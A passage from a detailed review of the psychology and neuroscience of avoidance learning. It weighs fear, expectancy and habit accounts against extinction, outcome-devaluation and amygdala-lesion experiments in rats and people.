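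Women whose social anxiety was one standard deviation above the average pressed on an estimated 63 percent of trials with the threatening face, compared with 36 percent for women one standard deviation below it. A woman with average social anxiety would therefore press on about half of these trials, down from about 80 percent in training. But the corresponding estimates for the safe face were 43 and 22 percent, so much of the pressing depended little on which face had preceded the shock. The extra extinction trials did not remove the fear, since the threatening face still produced more sweating and a higher expectation of shock.

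*Avoidance of learnt fear*, a review by Wong, Wirth and Pittig (2022), cites three further studies in which people avoided again after extinction during which the avoidance response was blocked. The return of avoidance seems well established, but what sustains it is less clear, because fear is hard to eliminate in people who have learned to expect a shock.

### Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory

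Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that an animal avoids because of what it expects to happen. As Krypotos and colleagues describe it, their theory has an emotional part, in which the signal comes to evoke fear much as Mowrer had said, and a cognitive part, which explains the avoidance.

1. The animal prefers no shock to shock.
2. It has learned to expect no shock if it responds to the signal.
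3. It has learned to expect a shock if it does not respond.
4. It therefore responds, because it expects this to bring the outcome it prefers.
5. Each response brings no shock, as the animal expected. It never finds out what would have happened if it had not responded, so it goes on expecting a shock in that case.

This explains why Solomon's dogs kept jumping after the experimenters had turned the shock off for good. The theory also solves the old problem of how a shock that never happens can reward a jump, because the absence of a shock can matter to an animal that expected one.

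Fear plays no part in these five steps. Fear may be strong early in training and then fade, but the animal should keep avoiding as long as it still prefers no shock and expects one if it stays. Seligman and Johnston's theory doesn't require a habit either, because avoidance can be a goal-directed action. A volunteer who was convinced that the shock generator was unplugged should stop pressing the button at once, because pressing would no longer achieve anything, whereas someone pressing out of habit would continue for a while.

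Seligman and Johnston's theory suggests that avoidance should last indefinitely if the animal never fails to respond, yet avoidance trained with a weak shock can disappear quickly. Defenders can say that animals sometimes respond late or not at all, and learn from the result. Krypotos and colleagues also point out that Seligman and Johnston did not explain how fear and expectation are related. The theory therefore cannot explain why fear that has faded comes back when the experimenter blocks the response.

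Peter Lovibond filled this gap with a later version in which expecting a shock produces fear. A person with a working button is calm because they expect no shock, but becomes afraid without the button because they then expect one. Lovibond also assumed that people learn this as explicit knowledge they could put into words, which is plausible for laboratory volunteers but harder to apply to rats.

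### What people expect when they avoid

Lovibond and his colleagues tested these ideas in *Evidence for expectancy as a mediator of avoidance and anxiety* (2008). A five-second signal warned volunteers of a shock, and they could cancel the shock by pressing the correct button out of several. During the ten seconds before the shock was due, they rated how much they expected it. Their ratings fell once they learned the correct response and rose again when that response was unavailable.

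Skin conductance followed the same pattern, but only when the experimenters required a press on every trial. Otherwise, anxiety about performing the task interfered with the measure. These results support Lovibond's link between expectation and fear. But because expectation and fear rose and fell together, the results cannot establish which one caused the button presses.

*Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses* comes closer to measuring the expectation that matters most to the theory, which is what people think will happen if they do nothing. The 61 volunteers could prevent an unpleasant sound, and did so on about 92 percent of trials with the warning signal. Before they could avoid the sound, their expectation ratings averaged 90 in one group and 86 in the other. After this training, they were asked whether they would expect the sound if they did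 not respond, and the averages were 77 and 80. Their expectation had fallen only a little, even though they had prevented most of the sounds.

According to the theory, this belief survives because avoidance keeps people from testing it. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) taught people to press a button to avoid a signalled shock, then repeatedly presented the signal without the shock. One group could press the button during these trials and the other could not. In a final test without the button, the group that had been unable to press showed the usual decline in both expectation of shock and skin conductance. The other group still expected the shock and reacted strongly. Both groups had seen the same number of harmless signals, but the uninterrupted use of the button gave the second group a reason to think that pressing it had prevented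 the shock.

Whether people learn that a signal has become harmless seems to depend on how completely their response prevents harm. In both experiments in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, people did not learn this if their response ruled out the threat altogether. This would be expected if people attribute the missing shock to their own action.

Jan De Houwer and colleagues studied what people learn about an avoidance response. In their experiment, which Krypotos and colleagues describe, pressing one key canceled the shock after one signal, and pressing another key canceled it after a second signal. The experimenters later delivered shocks when people pressed the first key without any signal. People still expected that key to prevent the shock after its signal, because they had learned a rule about the key and the signal together.

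Krypotos and colleagues consider this partly inconsistent with Seligman and Johnston's theory because the key had come to predict shock. But the theory requires only the expectation that pressing works when the signal is on, and the extra shocks did not contradict that.

### How the cost of avoiding affects persistence

If avoidance depends on expecting harm, whether it continues after extinction should depend heavily on how burdensome the response is. Suppose a volunteer considers a shock 100 times as bad as the effort of a click. Clicking is worthwhile whenever the volunteer thinks the chance of a shock without it is above 1 percent. If the response instead means losing a small payment, which the volunteer considers 30 times as bad as a click, it is worthwhile only when the chance seems to be above 30 percent. Extinction that lowers the expected chance of shock from 90 percent to 5 percent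 would stop the volunteer from giving up the payment but not from clicking.

How demanding a response is should also affect what people learn afterwards. People who skip a demanding response find that no shock comes, which lowers their expectation further, while those who keep making an easy one never find this out, so their remaining 5 percent expectation can last indefinitely. An effortless response may therefore persist much longer than a demanding one, even if both start from the same belief.

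The rats that still had a platform during extinction fit the second part of this argument. Staying on the platform meant missing food, and their avoidance fell sharply within 15 tones as they came down and received no shock. The dogs in Solomon's shuttle box missed no food by jumping, so they had less reason to stay put and find out whether the shock would still come. But the dogs' shocks had also been far stronger, so missed food is only one possible reason the rats stopped avoiding sooner.

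However, seven of those 23 rats still used the platform heavily at the test, despite the drawback of doing so. Wong and colleagues cite several studies in which people kept avoiding after it began to have drawbacks, and preliminary evidence that people with anxiety disorders are more willing than others to accept those drawbacks even when there is no threat.

They also describe an experiment by Lemmens and colleagues (2021) in which people could approach a feared signal to gain a reward, and could then cancel the shock by giving up the reward. Those who approached gave it up on only 27 percent of trials. The people most worried about the shock had probably already chosen not to approach, so the low rate probably reflects the boldness of those who remained as well as their reluctance to lose the reward.

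The platform and button experiments can't settle how much the cost of avoiding affects the return of avoidance, because neither Bravo-Rivera and colleagues nor Vervliet and Indekeu varied that cost while keeping everything else the same. It also makes little sense to compare the proportion of rats that sat on a platform with the proportion of trials on which people pressed a button. Vervliet and Indekeu called for experiments on the effect of cost.

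### When avoidance outlasts the expected shock

Neither expectancy theory nor fear theory easily explains the return of avoidance after extinction. When the experimenter blocks the response, the animal can learn that no shock follows if it does nothing. Its expectation of shock should fall, and it should have no reason to avoid when it can respond again. Krypotos and colleagues cite the usual success of response prevention in reducing avoidance as support for expectancy theory. By the same reasoning, the rats and people who start avoiding again are evidence against it.

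One defense is that extinction had not fully corrected the expectation. This is credible for the people, who still rated the danger signal as more threatening and whose response took almost no effort. But it is as hard to refute as the McAllisters' similar argument about fear. For the rats, the only measure of expectation is the suppression of their bar pressing, which Bravo-Rivera and colleagues used as a sign that the rats still connected the tone with shock.

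A better defense is that the animals corrected a different expectation. A rat that hears harmless tones in a box without a platform can learn that the tone is safe there, but it may not learn that the tone is also safe when a platform is present and the rat stays off it. The second button experiment supports this, because extinction reduced clicking more when people could see the button and leave it alone.

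Extinction can be tied to the setting where it happened. In *Avoided by Association*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2013) paired pictures of one object with shock, then showed them without shock under different room lighting. Afterwards, people moved a small figure toward or away from the pictures on a screen. Their tendency to move it away from the feared object faster was weaker under the lighting used during extinction and returned under the lighting used during the shocks.

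A fear theorist can use the same argument, since a change of surroundings can bring back fear as well as expectation. But in the button experiments, neither the volunteers' danger ratings nor the difference in their skin conductance between the lamps rose when the button returned. When the experimenters took the button away again, danger ratings rose above their level at the end of extinction, while the skin-conductance difference did not reliably increase. People seem to have regained some belief in the danger without a matching bodily reaction, which fits the expectation explanation a little better. The low readings while the button was available are less informative, because people who can cancel a shock have little reason to fear it.

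Sometimes, though, avoidance seems to outlast the expectation of harm. Wong and colleagues report that Mason and Richardson (2010) found that people still looked away from a signal after they had stopped expecting a shock. In another study they describe, people preferred a reward linked to a safe signal over an equally attractive one linked to a signal they had learned to fear, even though that fear had been extinguished. Wong and colleagues suggest that the signal had become unpleasant in itself, and that extinction reduces this dislike less than it reduces fear.

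The participants who moved the figure are a similar case. The experimenters had removed the shock electrodes before the task began, and moving the figure away achieved nothing. But a slightly faster key press is a much weaker form of avoidance than giving up food to sit on a platform. Dislike of the tone also would not explain why a rat chose the platform, because it could still hear the tone there.

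Habit could also explain the rats' behavior. After 90 trials of training, the tone and the platform together might have triggered the old response regardless of what the rat now expected. A rat acting on an uncorrected expectation would also climb onto the platform. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to change how much the rat minds the shock, or what its response achieves, and see whether it still responds.

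## Tests of whether well-trained avoidance is a habit

A rat that climbs back onto a safe platform after it has stopped fearing the tone may be acting out of habit, but the climbing alone does not show this. A habit continues whatever its result is currently worth to the animal. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects to achieve and how much it currently wants that result, but it can last just as long. Low fear does not show habit either. A calm rat may cross a shuttle box because it expects to be safe on the other side.

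Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, suggest that habit may explain why some animals avoid again after extinction with the avoidance response blocked. They cite an experiment by Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2020) in which overtraining, or continued training well after performance had stopped improving, made rats more likely to do this. But overtrained rats have also had more experience of avoidance working, so they may have both a stronger habit and a stronger expectation that avoidance will work.

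### The devaluation test

Outcome devaluation can distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. The experimenter makes the result of an action less valuable, then checks whether the animal performs it less. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard version, which Adams and Dickinson developed with food.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
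2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of pellets, or makes it nauseous after eating them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

Rats with moderate training press less for pellets they no longer want, so their pressing was goal-directed. After extensive training, they keep pressing.

Step 3 leaves out the pellets because a rat that received one could learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, a low rate of pressing from the start of the test must come from what the rat remembers about the lever and how much it now values the food.

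The test also has to rule out that the animal presses less because it is full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavor of a liquid food. Before one test they drank that flavor for 45 minutes, and before another they drank a different flavor. They drank similar amounts on both days, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had been earning.

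### What an animal gets for avoiding

This test is hard to run on avoidance because nothing happens after a successful response. An experimenter can feed a rat pellets until it no longer wants them, but cannot use this method to reduce the value of avoiding a shock.

One test is to make the harm itself less unpleasant and see whether avoidance drops. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Hendersen and Graham (1979), for example, used rats that avoided heat. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*, argue that none of these experiments showed a drop in avoidance from the beginning of the test. Any later drop could reflect what the animals learned during the test. The experiments also usually did not vary the amount of training, so they could not show a goal-directed action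 turning into a habit.

Sears and colleagues instead followed each avoidance response with a tone. If no shock comes after the tone, it becomes a safety signal, meaning a cue that predicts the absence of shock. Konorski and Miller proposed in 1936 that safety signals reward avoidance. If so, the signal is an outcome much like a food pellet, and an experimenter can change the signal's value.

*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (2024) provides evidence that people will work for a safety signal. Volunteers pressed a space bar to prevent something unpleasant, and a successful press produced a safety signal. The experimenters then introduced two new cues. Pressing produced the old safety signal during one cue and no signal during the other, and people pressed more during the first.

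However, people might press for any change on a screen, so the experimenters compared the safety signal with a new signal. They found no difference when the two signals were similar, but people preferred the safety signal when the new one differed in both color and shape. This suggests that people were responding to what they had learned about the safety signal, and that they treated similar signals as safe too.

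An animal may also have a safety signal that the experimenter did not add. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (2025), mice crossed a hurdle to end a warning signal and prevent a shock. The researchers recorded from nerve fibers running from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation. Activity in these fibers grew with training and peaked twice, once as the mouse set off and again as it reached safety. The mouse could have used the end of the warning signal as a sign that it was safe. So in most shuttle-box experiments, an added tone is only one of the things an animal gets by crossing.

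### Five days of training or twenty

In a preprint posted without peer review, Sears and colleagues trained rats in a two-way shuttle box with a burst of white noise as the warning signal. Crossing to the other side within 15 seconds ended the noise, prevented a half-second shock and produced a five-second tone. The rats had 30 trials a day for either 5 days, which the researchers call moderate training, or 20 days.

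By the fifth day, the rats that stayed in the experiment were avoiding on nearly every trial, so the longer training continued well past the point where they could improve. Their average crossing time stayed at about five seconds but became less variable. This regularity suggests habit, but an animal pursuing a goal can also be very regular.

The next day, the experimenters took the rats to a different box to change the value of the tone. The moderately trained males were in three groups:

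- In the *devalued* group, the rats heard the tone 40 times, each time with a shock at the end of it.
- In the *valued* group, the rats had 40 tones and 40 shocks, but never together.
- In the *control* group, the rats also had 40 tones that ended in shock. But in their earlier training, crossing had switched off the lights instead of producing the tone, so the tone was new to them.

Every rat then returned to the shuttle box for two tests and heard the white noise 15 times in each. Crossing did not end the noise, and there were no tones or shocks.

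The tone had become a safety signal. Rats in the valued group froze in the new box because of the shocks, but stopped freezing when the tone came on. Rats in the devalued group learned to fear the tone more slowly than the control rats did, as expected if they had started out thinking it was safe.

After moderate training, males in the devalued group crossed much less than males in either other group, and the difference was clearest in the first three test trials. Sears and colleagues describe this as a near-complete collapse of avoidance. The tone was never played during the tests, so the rats must have remembered that crossing used to produce it.

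The control rats had also received 40 shocks with the tone, and they still avoided, which makes this result much more convincing. Fear of the tone disrupted avoidance only when the rat's own crossing had produced that tone in training.

Moderately trained rats whose tone was still valuable ran when the warning noise sounded, and froze less during it than rats whose tone had been devalued. This is probably the best evidence that avoidance can be both calm and goal-directed. Running and freezing compete, as in other shuttle boxes, so the low level of freezing does not prove that the rats were unafraid. But their behavior changed with the value of the outcome they expected, which would not have happened if it were a habit.

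By contrast, overtrained males in the devalued group crossed about as often as those in the valued group, and just as quickly, even though they had learned to fear the tone. After the 40 pairings of the tone with shock, they froze to it in the shuttle box, in the box where the pairings took place and in an unfamiliar open space. The tone now signaled danger instead of safety, so a rat that took this into account had some reason not to cross.

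Sears and colleagues conclude that overtraining had turned avoidance into a habit, but they analyzed the moderately trained and overtrained rats separately. A reliable difference in one experiment and not in the other does not show that the two effects differ in size. The overtrained comparison included only eight devalued and seven valued rats, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. These two groups did differ in how much they froze to the warning noise in the first of the two tests (p = 0.036), but not in the second.

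Another objection is that an overtrained rat might still be crossing to prevent the shock. The experimenters had changed the value of the tone, but the shock was as unpleasant as before. Perhaps both matter to a rat while it is learning, and later only the shock does. Its crossing would then still be goal-directed, even though it was insensitive to the tone's value. The behavioral results alone cannot exclude this.

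The results also come only from rats that learned well. Sears and colleagues removed any rat that had not reached 70 percent successful avoidance by the fifth day. Across several of their experiments, they classed 12 of 62 males and 7 of 50 females as poor avoiders. Excluding them was sensible, because a habit test would mean little if the animal had barely learned the response. But the findings may not describe animals that learn slowly or avoid only some of the time.

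### Suppressing parts of the striatum

The striatum, a region deep in the brain, helps to select actions. In experiments with food, goal-directed lever pressing depends on the rear of its dorsomedial part, toward the middle of the brain, while habitual pressing depends on its dorsolateral part, toward the side. Sears and colleagues tested whether avoidance depends on the same areas.

The experimenters used a virus to make nerve cells in one area produce an artificial receptor. Injecting a drug that acts on the receptor then temporarily reduced activity there. They tested each rat once with the drug and once without it, so they could compare each rat with itself. All the rats were male.

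| Training | Rats | Tone | Area suppressed | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 | Safe | Rear dorsomedial | Fell |
| 5 days | 8 | Safe | Front dorsomedial | No reliable change |
| 5 days | 7 | Safe | Dorsolateral | No reliable change |
| 20 days | 6 | Safe | Rear dorsomedial | No reliable change |
| 20 days | 10 | Safe | Dorsolateral | No reliable change |
| 20 days | 13 | Paired with shock | Dorsolateral | Fell |

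The last two rows are the most informative. Suppressing the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained rats reduced avoidance when the tone had come to signal shock, but not when it still signaled safety. This is consistent with overtrained avoidance being a habit that depends on this area. A rat that can no longer rely on habit may still remember why it learned to cross, which gives it a reason to keep crossing if the tone still signals safety, but less reason if the tone now signals shock.

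These results also help answer the objection that overtrained rats were crossing to prevent the shock. If they were, changing the meaning of the tone should have made little difference when the dorsolateral striatum was suppressed, because crossing would still have seemed a good way to prevent the shock. Instead, avoidance fell only in the rats for which the tone had become a danger signal. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because the overtrained rats must have kept some memory of the link between crossing and the tone for it to affect their behavior once the drug had taken effect.

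The drug itself had side effects. After an injection, some males, including rats without the artificial receptor, became less active, squinted and breathed with difficulty. Sears and colleagues report that these effects subsided within 10 to 20 minutes. The tests began 10 minutes after the injection, but the first warning noise came five minutes later, and four of the six groups avoided normally despite receiving the same drug. A general illness would not explain why avoidance fell in the other two.

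The groups were small, and the finding that overtrained rats did not need the rear dorsomedial striatum comes from only six animals. Still, it is the study's strongest evidence that training changes how a rat controls avoidance. It fits with research using food rewards and comes from comparisons within the same animals.

### Female rats

Female rats learned to avoid about as well as males, but devaluing the tone had no effect on their avoidance after either 5 or 20 days. The fear tests suggest a simpler explanation for this than females forming habits sooner.

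Overtrained females in the devalued group froze 53 percent of the time when they heard the tone in the box where it had been paired with shock, but only 5 percent of the time when they heard it in the shuttle box. They had learned that the tone was dangerous in one place and apparently did not think it was dangerous elsewhere, so the tone was not devalued in the shuttle box.

Sears and colleagues tried to solve this by pairing the tone with shock inside the shuttle box. Avoidance then collapsed in the valued group too, so the groups could not be usefully compared. Halving the number of tones and shocks did not help. In another experiment, they closed the door between the compartments during the pairings. The rats avoided more in the later tests, but the groups still did not differ, and devalued females feared the tone in the shuttle box only when the door was closed again.

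The devaluation results therefore do not show whether females' avoidance was a habit. Failed devaluation can easily look like habit. If the experimenters had measured only crossing, the moderately trained females would have looked just like the overtrained males.

### Free safety signals

In another test, called contingency degradation, experimenters weaken the connection between an action and its result but keep the result valuable. A rat that presses a lever for food usually presses less if the experimenter also delivers free food, even though pressing still works.

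For this test, Sears and colleagues used a procedure without a warning signal. Shocks came every five seconds until the rat crossed the box. Crossing produced a brief tone and 30 seconds without shock. After the rats had learned this, some also received free tones during the safe periods, with a one-in-three chance of a tone every five seconds. Each free tone brought additional shock-free time.

Males that received free safety signals made about half as many avoidance responses as males that did not. This reduction was barely significant in the 17 males (p = 0.049) but more reliable in 37 females, whom different experimenters tested at two institutions. Females therefore do seem to avoid in a goal-directed way after moderate training. This test may suit them better because the tone keeps its meaning and they never leave the training box.

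Part of the reduction may have occurred because the free tones came with free safety, which left the rats with much less need to cross, whether or not they cared about the tone. With six chances in 30 seconds, a rat would go without a free tone only about 9 percent of the time (2/3 to the power of 6).

The males with free tones also made about half as many escape responses (crossings after a shock) as the other males, even though they received about as many shocks. Need alone does not explain this difference, because free tones came only during safe periods, so a rat being shocked still had to cross to stop the shock. Perhaps the rats had learned that safety often came without a response, and became less inclined to run for it.

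The test by Sears and colleagues supports the claim that avoidance is goal-directed at first. They did not repeat it after overtraining, so it cannot show that avoidance later becomes a habit.

### A safety signal that rats seemed to ignore

Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) reached a less clear-cut conclusion in an earlier paper, *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*. They trained rats to press a lever to avoid shock, with a safety signal after each press, then changed the signal's value by pairing it with morphine.

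When the rats returned to the lever and pressing produced no signal, those that had experienced the signal paired with morphine pressed at the same rate as those that had not. The groups differed only once pressing produced the signal again. The morphine had therefore changed the signal's value, but this did not affect pressing until the rats encountered the signal. Fernando and colleagues concluded that the pressing was habitual with respect to the safety signal.

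These results make it harder to say how much training turns avoidance into a habit. The two studies trained rats to perform different actions, and one paired a signal with morphine while the other made it predict a shock. A rat might overlook a change in how pleasant a signal is but notice a change from safety to danger. Lever pressing without a warning signal may also become habitual sooner than crossing a box at the sound of a noise. Without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, there is no good reason to assume that avoidance is generally goal-directed after 5 days of training and habitual after 20.

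### Disconnecting the shock from a person's wrist

Devaluation is easier with people because an experimenter can disconnect the shock and tell them so. De Wit and colleagues describe two experiments in which Claire Gillan and colleagues did this with people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition involving intrusive thoughts and repetitive acts such as checking or washing.

In the first experiment, participants learned to avoid two shocks, and the experimenters then disconnected one of them. After three training trials with each signal, people with OCD ignored the signal for the disconnected shock as well as healthy people did. After another 30 trials with each signal, people with OCD kept responding to it more than healthy people did. In the second experiment, everyone had 40 trials with each signal, and people with OCD were again worse at ignoring the signal for the disconnected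 shock.

Fear does not seem to explain the difference. Ball and Gunaydin report that people with OCD avoided more without any fear-related difference in skin conductance. A general tendency toward caution does not seem to explain it either, since a person who presses a pedal just in case should have done so after the brief training too. But longer practice may have made the people with OCD more attached to a precaution that had always worked.

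It is also unclear whether people with OCD form stronger habits or have more trouble overriding ordinary ones. Someone may know that the shock is disconnected and still fail to stop a practiced movement in time. In the second experiment, people with OCD had unusual activity in the caudate, roughly the human counterpart of the rat's dorsomedial striatum. De Wit and colleagues, who include Gillan, think this reflects a problem with goal-directed control.

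If practice builds avoidance habits, overtraining should also produce them in healthy people. De Wit and colleagues tried to show this with 74 students. A white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and the student had three-quarters of a second to press the matching foot pedal. One group practiced twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock device and told the students they would get no more shocks there.

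The longer training did not make the students more likely to keep avoiding the disconnected shock. It also did not produce habits in a version that used a loud noise instead of the shock, or in three experiments with rewards. Two of the reward experiments followed the design of Tricomi et al. (2009), the only earlier study in which longer practice had made people less sensitive to devaluation.

These failures are important, but the shock experiment was a fairly mild test of overtraining. The students had 33 trials with each signal in one session, whereas even the moderately trained rats had 150 trials over five days. The experimenters had also told the students exactly what each pedal did and which shock was disconnected, and rats never get such instructions. The experiment shows that a single session of simple practice does not create a stubborn avoidance habit in most healthy people, but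 it does not rule out that years of checking a lock could create one.

### When failed devaluation looks like habit

People may have habits they can suppress. In several experiments, people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time. A devaluation test that allows time to think could therefore miss a habit.

The opposite mistake is to find a habit where there is none. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, studied this using rewards. Their 107 participants pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both worth money. Some trained for one day and others for three. The experimenters then announced that gold would reduce their earnings.

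Three days of training did not make people more likely to keep working for gold. Most people in both groups stopped. Those who continued tended to be people who had not rated gold as clearly worse than diamonds after the announcement, which suggests that they had missed or misunderstood it and were still trying to earn something they thought was valuable.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed two studies in which experimenters had tried to devalue a snack by having people eat a lot of it. Again, the procedure had often not worked well on the people who seemed to have a habit. The snack's average rating had fallen, which obscured that some participants still wanted it.

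This is a strong objection to inferring habit from persistence in individual people. It is less damaging to the evidence from overtrained male rats, because Sears and colleagues checked that those rats feared the tone in the shuttle box itself. It may apply to some people with OCD, who could find it harder to believe that a shock is disconnected. But an explanation based on such doubts would also have to account for why these people kept avoiding only after longer training.

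A recent test shows how difficult it is to rule out caution as an explanation for continued avoidance. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) trained people online to press a key within one second to prevent a scream or the sound of metal scraping on slate. They then turned one of the sounds down to 15 percent of its original volume and tested whether people still responded to its cue.

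Of the 443 people in the analysis, 237 stopped responding to that cue completely, and the other 206 responded at least some of the time. As a group, people pressed much less for the quieter sound than for the one that was still loud, but slightly more than for a cue that had always meant silence. Those who pressed more for the quieter sound also reported a stronger urge to press and more difficulty holding back.

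These reports are consistent with habit, and the pressing was unrelated to how well people knew which cue went with which sound. But a quiet scream may still be unpleasant, and pressing a key took almost no effort, so a person could reasonably press to avoid a slight annoyance. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression pressed somewhat more, which could reflect stronger habits or a greater dislike of taking chances.

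Sallie and colleagues also did not test people early in training, so they could not tell whether practice had made anyone less sensitive to the change. A better version would compare short and long training, switch the unwanted sound off entirely and charge a small amount of money for each press. Someone who was merely being careful would then have little reason to keep pressing, while a person with a strong habit might press despite the charge.

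## Whether well-trained avoidance still needs the brain's fear circuits

Devaluation experiments test whether an animal avoids in order to get a particular result, but not whether fear triggers the avoidance. A rat may pursue safety without being afraid, and fear may trigger a habit. A rat with a fear-triggered habit would run whenever it was afraid, regardless of what was on the other side, and would not run if the fear went away. To test whether fear no longer drives avoidance, an experimenter has to reduce the fear, or disable the part of the brain that produces it, and see whether the avoidance continues.

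The obvious part to disable is the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei (small groups of nerve cells) deep in each side of the brain. Nader, Majidishad and colleagues (2001), in *Damage to the Lateral and Central, but Not Other, Amygdaloid Nuclei*, found that rats could not learn to fear a sound after damage to the lateral or central nucleus, but could after damage to the others. A conference abstract by Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2010), *Acquisition of sidman active avoidance in rats*, sets out the usual model. In this model, the lateral nucleus stores the link between signal and shock and sends this information to the other two nuclei. The central nucleus then produces freezing and other automatic reactions, while the basal nucleus motivates and rewards actions such as crossing a shuttle box. The model draws on work by Prin Amorapanth and colleagues (2000), who taught rats to fear a tone and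 then let them end the tone by moving. Basal damage impaired learning to end the tone but left the fear intact, and central damage did not impair that learning.

### Damage before training and after it

Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues used a shuttle box in which a rat could prevent shocks by crossing at least once every 30 seconds. There was no warning signal, so the rats had only the box itself to fear. In one experiment, reported earlier in a conference abstract (Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain, 2009), they damaged one nucleus in each rat before eight training sessions. Rats with lateral or basal damage avoided less than undamaged rats from the third session on. Rats with central damage avoided more than undamaged rats in the first two sessions, as expected if freezing normally interferes with avoidance.

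For the other experiment, Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2008), in *Performance of well-trained sidman active avoidance in rats is amygdala-independent*, another conference abstract, trained rats for 15 daily sessions before damaging the same nuclei. The rats then had three more sessions. Among those that had learned well, damage to any one of the three nuclei had no effect on avoidance. (A full paper followed in 2010.)

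About a fifth of the rats were still not avoiding after ten sessions. The researchers destroyed the central nucleus in these rats, expecting them to freeze less and start to learn. Instead, the rats avoided at full strength in the first session afterwards. They had apparently already learned the response but were freezing too much to make it.

The results from the poor avoiders suggest that freezing is an unreliable measure of how strongly fear drives avoidance, because removing the source of their freezing allowed them to avoid. Their lateral and basal nuclei were intact, so they may still have been afraid, and that fear may have driven them across the box once they no longer froze.

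### Avoidance with a warning signal

Results with a warning signal appear different at first. In *The role of amygdala nuclei in the expression of auditory signaled two-way* (2010), rats learned to cross when they heard a sound, and the researchers damaged the amygdala once performance had leveled off. Damage to the lateral nucleus, the basal nucleus or both impaired avoidance, while damage to the central nucleus had very little effect. A chemical that kills nerve cells but spares the fibers passing through the area had the same effect on avoidance, so the impairment was not simply due to cut fibers. As in the task without a signal, destroying the central nucleus immediately enabled avoidance in rats that had failed to learn.

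The difference may lie in how long the rats kept training after their performance leveled off. In a 2012 conference abstract, *The transition to amygdala-independent defensive behavior*, Klein, Moscarello and colleagues reported damaging the lateral nucleus of the amygdala after 5, 10, 15 or 20 daily sessions with a warning signal. The damage impaired avoidance severely after 5 or 10 sessions, moderately after 15, and not at all after 20.

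| Task | When the damage came | Lateral | Basal | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signal | Before training | Less avoidance | Less avoidance | More avoidance at first |
| No warning signal | After 15 sessions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Warning signal | When performance leveled off | Less avoidance | Less avoidance | Very little effect |
| Warning signal | After 20 sessions | No effect | Not tested | Not tested |

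Rats that lost the lateral nucleus after five training sessions could avoid again if Klein and colleagues retrained them, but rats that lose it before any training never learn to avoid. Early training with a working amygdala seems to prepare other parts of the brain to take over. Because rats can relearn after the surgery, the lack of effect in overtrained rats could partly reflect quick relearning, since a rat that was slow to cross would presumably have got a shock to remind it.

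Twenty sessions also take longer than five, so the change might come from the passage of time. Klein and colleagues were still testing this when they wrote the abstract. A student poster by Kreitlow, Keppler and Moscarello (2021), *Time Following Initial Acquisition is Sufficient to Make Signaled Active Avoidance Dependent*, makes this more plausible. Whether or not the rats kept training, their avoidance came to depend over time on the retrosplenial cortex, which helps to maintain old unpleasant memories. The amygdala may not follow the same schedule, but the overtrained animals in these experiments had always started training longer ago as well.

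The experiments with a warning signal also did not test the basal nucleus after overtraining. In *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses*, researchers damaged either the lateral or the basal nucleus four weeks after rats had learned to fear a cue. Rats with lateral damage still kept away from the cue, but rats with basal damage did not. Keeping away from a cue is simpler than a practiced shuttle response, but avoidance that no longer needs the lateral nucleus may still need another part of the amygdala.

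### What a lesion can show about fear

Klein and colleagues interpret their result as avoidance turning into an automatic habit, as Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues had predicted. Neither team devalued what the rats gained by crossing, so neither tested for habit. The interpretation fits Sears and colleagues' finding that overtrained males ignore devaluation and rely on a different part of the striatum. But a rat without a lateral nucleus could also cross because it remembers that crossing leads to safety.

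The inference from the amygdala to fear is uncertain too, partly because "fear" can mean two things. It can mean a conscious feeling, which rats cannot report and a lesion experiment therefore cannot measure. It can also mean an internal functional state that a threat triggers and that causes freezing, interrupts feeding and prompts defensive action. Lesions can provide evidence about this functional state, provided that they remove its effects other than avoidance. The most convincing result would be an overtrained rat that, after the lesion, still avoids but no longer freezes or stops feeding at the warning signal.

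Experimenters need to make that check because rats can become afraid by other routes. In *Amygdala-dependent and amygdala-independent pathways for contextual fear conditioning*, Ponnusamy, Poulos and Fanselow (2007) temporarily switched off the lateral and basal nuclei together. With intensive training, rats still learned to fear a place where they had received shocks, eventually as much as normal rats did. But when rats had learned with these nuclei working, switching the nuclei off abolished even overtrained fear. The second finding strengthens the case for avoidance without fear, because if overtrained fear still depends on the amygdala, avoidance that survives amygdala damage has probably come to depend on something else. However, Ponnusamy and colleagues switched the nuclei off only briefly, while rats that recover from surgery have time to develop other routes.

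It would be just as risky to conclude that avoidance needs fear whenever it needs the amygdala. Damage to the basal nucleus of the amygdala stops rats from avoiding but not from learning to fear a sound. Ramirez, Moscarello and colleagues (2015), in *Active Avoidance Requires a Serial Basal Amygdala to Nucleus Accumbens Shell Circuit*, found that signaled avoidance depends on signals from the basal nucleus to the nucleus accumbens. That pathway might carry fear to the areas that start an action, or it might carry the value of reaching safety, and damaging it would stop avoidance in either case.

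### Adding fear to a practiced response

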